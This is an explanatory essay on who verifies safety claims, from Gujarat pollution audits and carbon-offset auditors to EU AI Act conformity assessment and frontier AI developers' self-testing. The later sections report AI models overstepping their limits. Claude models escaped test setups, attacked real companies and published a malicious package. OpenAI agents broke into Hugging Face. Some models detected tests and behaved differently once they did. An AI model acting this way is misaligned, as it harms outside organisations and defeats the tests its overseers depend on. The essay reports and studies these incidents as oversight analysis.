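Gujarat adopted the main changes across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the revised scheme also included a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Reform was easier there because the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system did not work.

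India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in who has authority and what the public can see, which could undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and its results might fade if the people who recheck the auditors began to collude with them.

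### Claims that nobody can measure twice

Auditors of carbon offsets have to judge something less tangible than smoke. A company buys credits from a project that promises to reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by protecting a forest. The project's developer chooses and pays an auditor, who must approve the claim before a registry issues the credits. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Cynthia Giles, who once ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, argue that these auditors cannot guarantee that the credits are genuine.

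They examined 95 projects known to have received too many credits from Verra, the largest registry. *Caveat emptor*, their reply in REDD-Monitor, reports that 21 of the 33 auditors Verra approved at the time had worked on at least one of these projects. They take this as a sign that the problem lies with the system rather than with a few bad firms. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that, out of 2,485 projects, they picked ones they already knew to be overstated. They had said openly that the sample was not representative. But the figure is also weak evidence because the 95 projects went through 305 audits, so a busy firm might well appear in the list even if it was usually careful. There was also no comparison group of auditors whom the developers had not paid.

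Their account of why such audits are hard is more persuasive. The number of credits a forest project should receive depends on how many trees people would have felled without it, and an engineer can't measure that by returning ten days later. The auditors' trade association replied that its members check whether a project followed the registry's method, and that the registry is responsible for the integrity of the credits. Even if that is a fair description of the job, an auditor can do it properly and still approve credits for trees that nobody was going to cut down.

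Auditors can also be biased without receiving a bribe or even a fee. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Coglianese describes laboratory experiments in which merely telling auditors that they worked for someone biased their judgement. Giles describes another experiment in which financial auditors had to justify their reasoning to a panel, which made them more biased. These results suggest that paying a reviewer from a common fund might not make her impartial if she still thinks of the manufacturer as her client.

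Only some of the evidence that an artificial agent is under control can be checked by repeating a measurement, as smokestack emissions were in Gujarat. A second tester can repeat a braking test on a wet track, so a regulator could reward the first tester for accuracy, much as in Gujarat. But where the evidence calls for judgement, as with a simulation, paying one reviewer for agreeing with another would reward her for guessing what her colleague will say.

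Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For a driverless car, a regulator could give the reviewer a test copy of the software with a known fault added, or a copy of the safety file with the failed runs removed. This would show whether she catches the kinds of faults the regulator thought to plant, but not whether she would find one nobody had imagined.

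The rest of the Gujarat system would also be harder to copy for software. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year, enough to make random assignment meaningful. If only a few firms can assess driving software, and most of them also want consulting work from manufacturers, random assignment does little to make the reviewer independent. Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. An honest report that a car drives badly would have less effect in the United States, which has no federal driving standard to judge the car against.

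## The European Union's AI and machinery laws: when a manufacturer may check itself

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can decide for itself whether the software meets the legal requirements, whereas factories in Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor. A company that sells software for reading emotions from people's faces may need an outside body to decide. A warehouse robot that relies on learned software to avoid hitting people comes mainly under a separate law on machinery, and its manufacturer may have to use an outside body.

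### From classification to the CE mark

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and border control. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment.

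Both rules leave gaps. A manufacturer may conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence decisions. The manufacturer must document and register that conclusion, but nobody has to approve it. The rule for products depends on older laws, most of which were not written with AI in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from outside assessment. An AI safety component in an exempt device is not classed as high-risk, however badly a failure might hurt the patient. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) present the link to older laws as a way to spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens. That is reasonable where the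 AI adds no new danger, but the classification does not depend on whether it does.

Once hiring software counts as high-risk, the company that makes it must look for risks, such as the software ranking women lower, and reduce them. It must check that the training data are suitable, make sure the software keeps logs, and tell employers how well it works and where it fails. The Act also requires human oversight, so a recruiter must be able to understand the software's limits, notice when something is wrong, and overrule or stop it. The software must be accurate, robust against faults and unexpected inputs, and secure against attack, each to an "appropriate" level for which the Act gives no figures.

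The company collects its evidence in a technical file, which describes the design, the data, the tests and their results, and the plan for monitoring the software after sale. Somebody then judges whether the file and the company's procedures satisfy the Act, a step called the conformity assessment. If they do, the company signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and may start selling.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so the first assessor has to judge versions of the system that do not exist yet.

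### Who decides whether the system complies

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. One is internal control, set out in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The manufacturer reviews its quality management system, which covers how it designs, tests and monitors the product. It also checks the technical file against the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes.

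Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to check products under EU law, assesses the system. It examines the quality management system and the technical file, can inspect the training and test data, and can demand more tests or run its own. It also carries out audits after the sale. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of these later audits, so a manufacturer that assesses itself has to do so only once unless it substantially changes the system.

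The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies to each listed use. The table adds two groups of machines from the EU's Machinery Regulation.

| Product | Who assesses it if the manufacturer fully applies official standards | Who assesses it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, benefits and other listed uses | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Biometric AI | Manufacturer or notified body, as the manufacturer prefers | Notified body |
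| Machines in Part A of the machinery list | Notified body | Notified body |
| Machines in Part B of the machinery list | Manufacturer, if it wishes | Notified body |

If no official standards exist, a company selling face recognition must have its product assessed by a notified body, but a company selling hiring software can still assess its own. This difference is odd, since both companies lack agreed standards.

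The Act's preamble explains this partly by certifiers' experience, which is mostly in product safety. Legislators therefore limited certifiers' role for other AI systems, at least at first, but made an exception for biometrics. The preamble also warns that errors in remote biometric identification can lead to biased results and discrimination. A false match may cause the police to stop an innocent person. Identification is also fairly easy for an outsider to test, because she can compare the software's matches with people whose identities she knows. She has no comparable set of correct answers for who deserved a job or what a person feels, although emotion recognition is also on the biometric list.

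If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. Otherwise the manufacturer may choose any notified body and pays it, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, takes the choice of assessor away from some companies. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can take the work away if the body does it badly. The company still pays the body directly, but Italy's experience with randomly assigned town auditors suggests that removing the company's choice could help anyway.

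The amendments also closed a gap for AI in products such as lifts. Under the original Act, a notified body might examine the AI without examining the company's procedures. The Commission's first proposal would have required a check on the procedures. But, as Jacobs and colleagues warned, it would have let some manufacturers avoid any check on the AI itself. The final text requires both checks. A manufacturer can still avoid a notified body where the product's own law lets it rely on official standards, but only if it has also applied standards that cover every AI requirement.

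### Standards that arrived late

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but leaves it to harmonised standards to turn this into something a tester can measure. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request through a joint committee, and companies take part in the work. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to prove that its method is good enough.

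The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards organisations missed their August 2025 deadline and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the Act. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

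A company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software before December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without any assessment. The rules apply to that software only if the company significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A manufacturer might therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would require an assessment.

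IBF Solutions, a product compliance consultancy, lists several published standards that manufacturers are expected to use under the Act. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. In July the EU's legislators still cited delayed standards as a reason for postponing the rules, and told the Commission to provide the necessary support in good time.

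Delay leaves companies uncertain and also affects who sets the standards. In June 2026, Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argued that manufacturers are now setting the standards against which they will measure their own systems. A company that certifies "appropriate" accuracy without a published figure has to decide what is appropriate. If somebody later complains, the company's record of that decision may be the only detailed account of what the law requires, and courts and regulators may end up adopting it.

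Suppose a city uses AI to look for fraud among 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones:

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 fraudulent claims

0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 honest claims

The system has classified about 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but about 85 per cent of the people it flags are honest. Without a standard, the manufacturer can choose which figure to put in the file as evidence of appropriate accuracy. It can also decide how carefully an official must review each flagged claim before the city stops a payment.

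The article's real example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard for error rates or human review forced the authority to correct its methods sooner. A standard would have given critics a figure to cite, though it might not have prevented the scandal, since officials also chose how to treat the families the algorithm flagged.

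The argument is strongest for systems that no outsider assesses. It needs some qualification because a court can reject the manufacturer's definition, and the article accepts that companies take this risk. Harmonised standards will not fully solve the problem, because companies that help write them have an interest in keeping them loose, and some conflicts between requirements are hard to settle in a technical committee. For example, the most accurate system might be one that no human can effectively oversee. The Act requires both accuracy and oversight but does not specify how much of one a manufacturer may give up for the other.

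### A trial self-assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a system of their own. It came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and the story changes depending on whether she seems angry, afraid, calm or surprised. Because the harmonised standards were not ready, the researchers used a catalogue of questions about trustworthy AI from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

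They began by rebuilding the original model, which nobody maintained any longer. It picked the right emotion 54 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The old documentation reported little beyond accuracy. When Autischer and colleagues tested the model, they found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, barely more than if it had considered all four emotions equally likely. They also measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its confidence. For four options the maximum is

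ln 4 ≈ 1.386

and the model scored 1.38. The training pictures also had no labels for age, race or gender, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added pictures, labelled the faces by demographic group and simulated bad lighting and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the assessment's 60 per cent minimum, and confidence rose to 79 per cent. They concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

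This is good evidence that self-assessment can improve a product. The questions helped the developers find problems they couldn't see from the accuracy figure, which they could then fix themselves. An outside assessor who read only the old documentation might have missed the low confidence.

It is weaker evidence that the finished model deserved to pass. The researchers tested the two models on different sets of pictures, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from easier pictures. If 79 per cent is the average confidence over all answers, the new model's confidence is too high, since it is right only 68 per cent of the time. It was right for nearly 70 per cent of white faces and 62 per cent of Black ones, a gap the researchers judged acceptable. For people aged 70 or over it was right only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers did not fix this because they could not find more pictures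 and older people were not the installation's main audience, though they said other uses would require a solution. These decisions may be sensible for an art installation, but the people who built the model made all of them. They also examined only two of the catalogue's six areas, for lack of time.

The researchers acknowledge that their trial could not show that the system complied with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and they did not set up the quality management and monitoring that the Act requires. Because emotion recognition counts as biometrics, a company that wanted to sell this system without harmonised standards to apply would have to go to a notified body, however thorough its self-assessment.

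### A warehouse robot that must stop for people

Suppose a company makes robots that carry shelves around a warehouse. A camera films the aisle, and a neural network trained on pictures of warehouses detects people and controls when the robot stops. If the network classifies a crouching worker as a box, the robot may run into her.

The robot comes under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but not those in Part A of a list of more dangerous products. Part A includes systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Manufacturers of Part A products need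 a notified body even if they follow a harmonised standard, according to NSAI, Ireland's standards authority.

The usual procedure is a type examination. The company sends the notified body its technical file and a sample robot, and the body decides whether the design is safe. The company then makes sure that each robot it builds matches the approved design.

A high success rate in the file may mean less than it seems. If a warehouse has 50 robots and each meets a person 200 times a day, there are

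50 × 200 = 10,000 encounters a day

A network that misses one person in 10,000 would miss about one every day. At one in a million, it would miss one every 100 days. To show that rate, the company would need about three million test encounters without a miss, by the same reasoning as for miles driven without a failure, so it would have to rely mainly on recorded or simulated scenes. The notified body should ask whether enough of these scenes showed people who were crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden behind a shelf.

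Whether the company needs a notified body depends on what "self-evolving" means. If the network keeps learning in the warehouse, its behaviour clearly evolves. But most manufacturers would probably freeze the network after training, so that it behaves the same way until the next update. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from the Danish technological institute DTI, notes that the term has no official definition. DTI applies it to software that uses machine learning and acts on generalisations from data, which would cover most trained networks. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also includes models frozen after training, because they evolved during training. Both organisations offer testing services, so a broad definition would bring them work.

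The law's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It tells manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests a machine that changes after sale. But the broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, and the crouching worker is in just as much danger. Minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that a group was still drafting guidance on AI in April. The guidance will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to decide between the two readings.

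The AI Act would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to the robot's stopping software. The July amendments moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it. The software can still be high-risk, but the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which will be true once the Commission has written those requirements.

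A robot that the company starts selling in March 2027 would reach the market after the Machinery Regulation takes effect but before the AI Act's detailed rules on training data do. If its software counts as self-evolving, a notified body must examine it against the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. Some of these concern learning machines. For example, the robot must stay within its defined task and movement space and be able to record data about its safety decisions. Poor training data are a likely reason for a robot to miss a crouching worker, so a good assessor would ask about them even without the AI Act's rules, as part of the general duty to reduce risk.

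The company could also fit a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within two metres, and use the neural network only to plan routes. Under the amended AI Act, software used solely for convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. With the scanner in place, a mistake by the network would delay the robot but not injure anyone. The robot would be slower because it would stop for boxes as well as people, but the company would probably avoid the notified body, and the warehouse would be safer. The scanner is a safety barrier of the kind Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe, and here the rules give the manufacturer a financial reason to build one.

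### Cost, capacity and conflicts of interest

The strongest practical argument for self-assessment is that there are too few competent assessors. An assessor must be designated for the particular kind of AI it checks, and the amended Act contains codes for different products and technologies, including one for emerging types such as agentic AI. To avoid a bottleneck, legislators allowed notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess AI under certain conditions, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The EU had the same problem in 2023, when it extended its deadlines for medical devices partly because notified bodies could not handle the work in time.

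Outside assessment also takes money and time, which small companies are least able to spare. A body experienced in certifying lifts might add little when assessing hiring software. A manufacturer that assesses itself remains responsible for the result. Market surveillance authorities can demand its technical file and order it to withdraw the system, and Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE mark does not protect it from product liability.

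The objection to self-assessment is that the company judging the evidence also profits from a favourable judgement. Carnahan and Phelps treat the power to remove bad products from the market as a point in favour of self-declaration. Authorities can remove software more easily than most products, but first they have to learn that something is wrong. Unlike a worker hit by a robot, an applicant whom the software ranked too low may know only that she did not get the job. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for an earlier check in the areas where the Act relies most on self-assessment.

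A notified body has a conflict of interest too, because it wants the manufacturer's business. Critics of the Act have objected that it relies on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess, and Volkswagen's diesels passed tests run or witnessed by such bodies. Still, a notified body has other clients and can lose its designation, so it can reject a manufacturer's product more easily than the manufacturer can.

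Under the Act, the Commission can extend the notified bodies' role to hiring, benefits and the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether the bodies have the capacity. Somebody will have to repeat some of the assessments to learn how well self-assessment has worked. Authorities could do this for a random sample of technical files, as the engineers in Gujarat did for a fifth of the auditors' readings. That would require far fewer assessors than checking every system before sale, and manufacturers would not know which files the authorities would choose.

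## Frontier AI models: developers test, and the law asks for disclosure

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that assesses its own hiring software must check it against requirements that legislators wrote, even if those requirements are vague. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write much of the standard themselves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide which dangers to test for, how much danger is too much, and whether a finished model stays below that level. The law mostly requires them to publish these decisions, and they do not need anyone's approval before they release the model.

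### From framework to release

A developer begins with a safety framework, a document that lists severe risks and sets out how the company will manage them. Most frameworks contain thresholds, levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A developer might, for example, set a threshold where a model gives real help to an untrained person who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and distinguishes "High" capabilities from "Critical" ones.

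The company's staff then test the model with expert questions and long practical tasks, and they try to trick it into misbehaving, which is known as red teaming. The results rarely settle whether the model has reached a threshold. A model that answers virology questions better than most virologists may still be a poor guide for a novice in a laboratory, so someone, normally the company itself, has to judge what the score means. The company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, releases the model, and publishes a system card, a report on the tests and the company's conclusions.

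The FAA writes the rules for airliners and issues the certificates, even when Boeing's staff make most of the findings. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and authorises the release itself. Government institutes and outside evaluators take part mainly when the developer invites them.

### One report and its testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, shows how the work divides in practice.

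| Subject | OpenAI tested | Outsiders who also tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests and resisting tricks | Yes | None listed |
| Health answers and factual errors | Yes | None listed |
| Alignment, such as obeying restrictions and not deceiving users | Yes | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Monitorability, or whether people can follow the model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour | Yes | UK AI Security Institute |

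These subjects fill about the first 70 pages, and the outside evaluations take up three or four of them. Page counts are a crude measure, because a short summary may cover weeks of work, but the card describes OpenAI's tests in far more detail than anyone else's. The UK institute is a government body but has no legal power over OpenAI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

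An outside test of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a visible effect. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The model could refuse a dangerous request itself, and separate filters could also block it. With the filters off, an early version refused only about 2 per cent of requests for one kind of dangerous biological help, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every one. The filters meant for the public release had blocked these requests throughout, but people sometimes find ways round filters, so the model's own refusals still matter.

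SecureBio chose its own methods and found a weakness in less than a week. The corrected version passed the test that the earlier one had failed, but this is weaker evidence about how it handles requests that aren't in the test. SecureBio could only report the problem, and nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the release if OpenAI had ignored the finding.

### How much an outside evaluator sees

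The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI models carry out long tasks and whether they might escape human control. Its recent work on Anthropic's models shows how much an evaluator's access can vary.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 by using it through an ordinary API, sending Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewing a researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

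METR saw much more when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and to describe, in general terms, which important evidence they covered. Readers can therefore tell how much of the argument is missing, but they cannot check that part.

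The same access led to a disagreement about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Competent people reached different conclusions from similar evidence, and no outside body was responsible for deciding who was right.

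METR took no payment for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, which avoids the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But it still depends on the developer for access, and companies might stop offering models to an evaluator known for harsh reports. Schwab and colleagues also cite evaluators' complaints that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to run their tests.

Some outsiders examine developers' reports instead of the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with OpenAI's and Google's to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are. Outsiders can make such a comparison without the developer's permission. It can reveal vague descriptions or missing tests, but it can't show that a reported result is wrong.

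### What the laws require

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a risk summary for new models; report serious incidents within 15 days | State attorney general, by suing |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A state oversight office and the attorney general |
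| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditor |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Evaluate models with systemic risk; assess and reduce the risks | The Commission's AI Office |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to have anyone else test the model.

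The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But no official has to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a developer can comply by setting a lax threshold, keeping to it and describing it truthfully.

New York's law resembles California's but requires developers to report incidents much faster. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, and its officials' work will include reading the frameworks.

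Illinois goes furthest on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. As in Gujarat, the value of these audits will depend on details such as who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anybody repeats the work. It will depend even more on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can confirm that the company followed it without judging whether it was adequate. Auditors of carbon offsets have a similarly narrow task. With annual audits, many models would also be released before an auditor examined them.

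The EU has the strongest public verifier, the AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. METR has a contract to help the Office develop ways to assess whether a model could escape control. This gives the Office expertise it may lack, though METR also relies on developers for access.

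A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the EU's arrangements do not require third-party evaluation. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and following it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

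### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Most other governments require less. In their August 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, 136 in total. Ninety of these, about two thirds, provided for self-assessment. Thirty allowed for assessment by an independent third party, and some offered a choice between the two.

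Only six of the 136 provisions were in binding law. Two of these, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law, require developers to evaluate their own models. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

The count gives a sentence in a strategy paper the same weight as a statute, and governments that publish more documents have more influence on the total. Thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions came from the state of New South Wales, and most of the 25 concern how public agencies use AI. Guidance can also have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

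The content of the evaluations these provisions call for is more worrying than who conducts them. Safety testing was the most common method, but most provisions that named it set no threshold for passing. Only four provisions, in New South Wales and India, called for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Under most of the others, an independent assessor could do excellent work without finding out whether the system was under control.

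Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar pattern using a different method and set of countries. They assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

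### Claude models outside the exercise

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

Another company had built the tests for Anthropic. In each one, Claude was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. One, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on a public software site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. A third, an internal research model, broke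 into unrelated systems but stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record with different evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

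The company acknowledged that its own testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The tests had never included an exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A driving test made up of listed manoeuvres can likewise miss failures that occur only in situations outside the list.

Preparing for an outside investigation improved the evidence. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some in which a model could have reached the internet. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

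Searching everything was necessary because the incidents were so rare. The first three came from six test runs. Somebody who read 1,000 of the 141,000 records at random would have had roughly this chance of finding at least one of the six:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

Random rechecks worked in Gujarat because false readings were common. To find rare misbehaviour, a reviewer needs access to all the records and a good way to search them, and the developer controls both.

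Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. Because models can detect tests, as Volkswagen's engine software could, a developer's results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than of how it behaves in tests.

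In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the models had a control gap that a safety barrier hid until it failed. The company that built the tests was responsible for the faulty set-up, but Anthropic still has to answer for switching off the safeguards while relying on somebody else's barrier. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run such tests. An outside tester would not necessarily have avoided the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case from August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

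California's SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. Under the law, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, and none of the four seems to qualify. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses. The public knows about the incidents because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

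### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's models had also caused real damage during a test. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing ground in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

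About a month later OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company cited a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

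The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

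Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the same information or violating its employees' privacy. The researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. They wrote in their letter that the company was developing its policies during the investigation, which makes an honest mistake by either side more likely.

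The dispute may make outside evaluation harder, whoever is right. An evaluator depends on employees to explain which records matter and which tests the company never ran. Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made others afraid to speak. If so, employees may become more cautious with METR even though OpenAI never told them to be. Members of Boeing's certification unit had a similar difficulty. OpenAI also has a fair point, because a company that opens its systems to outsiders needs to trust its staff to respect the limits, and will probably grant less access if it cannot. The letter asks for written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, which would benefit both sides.

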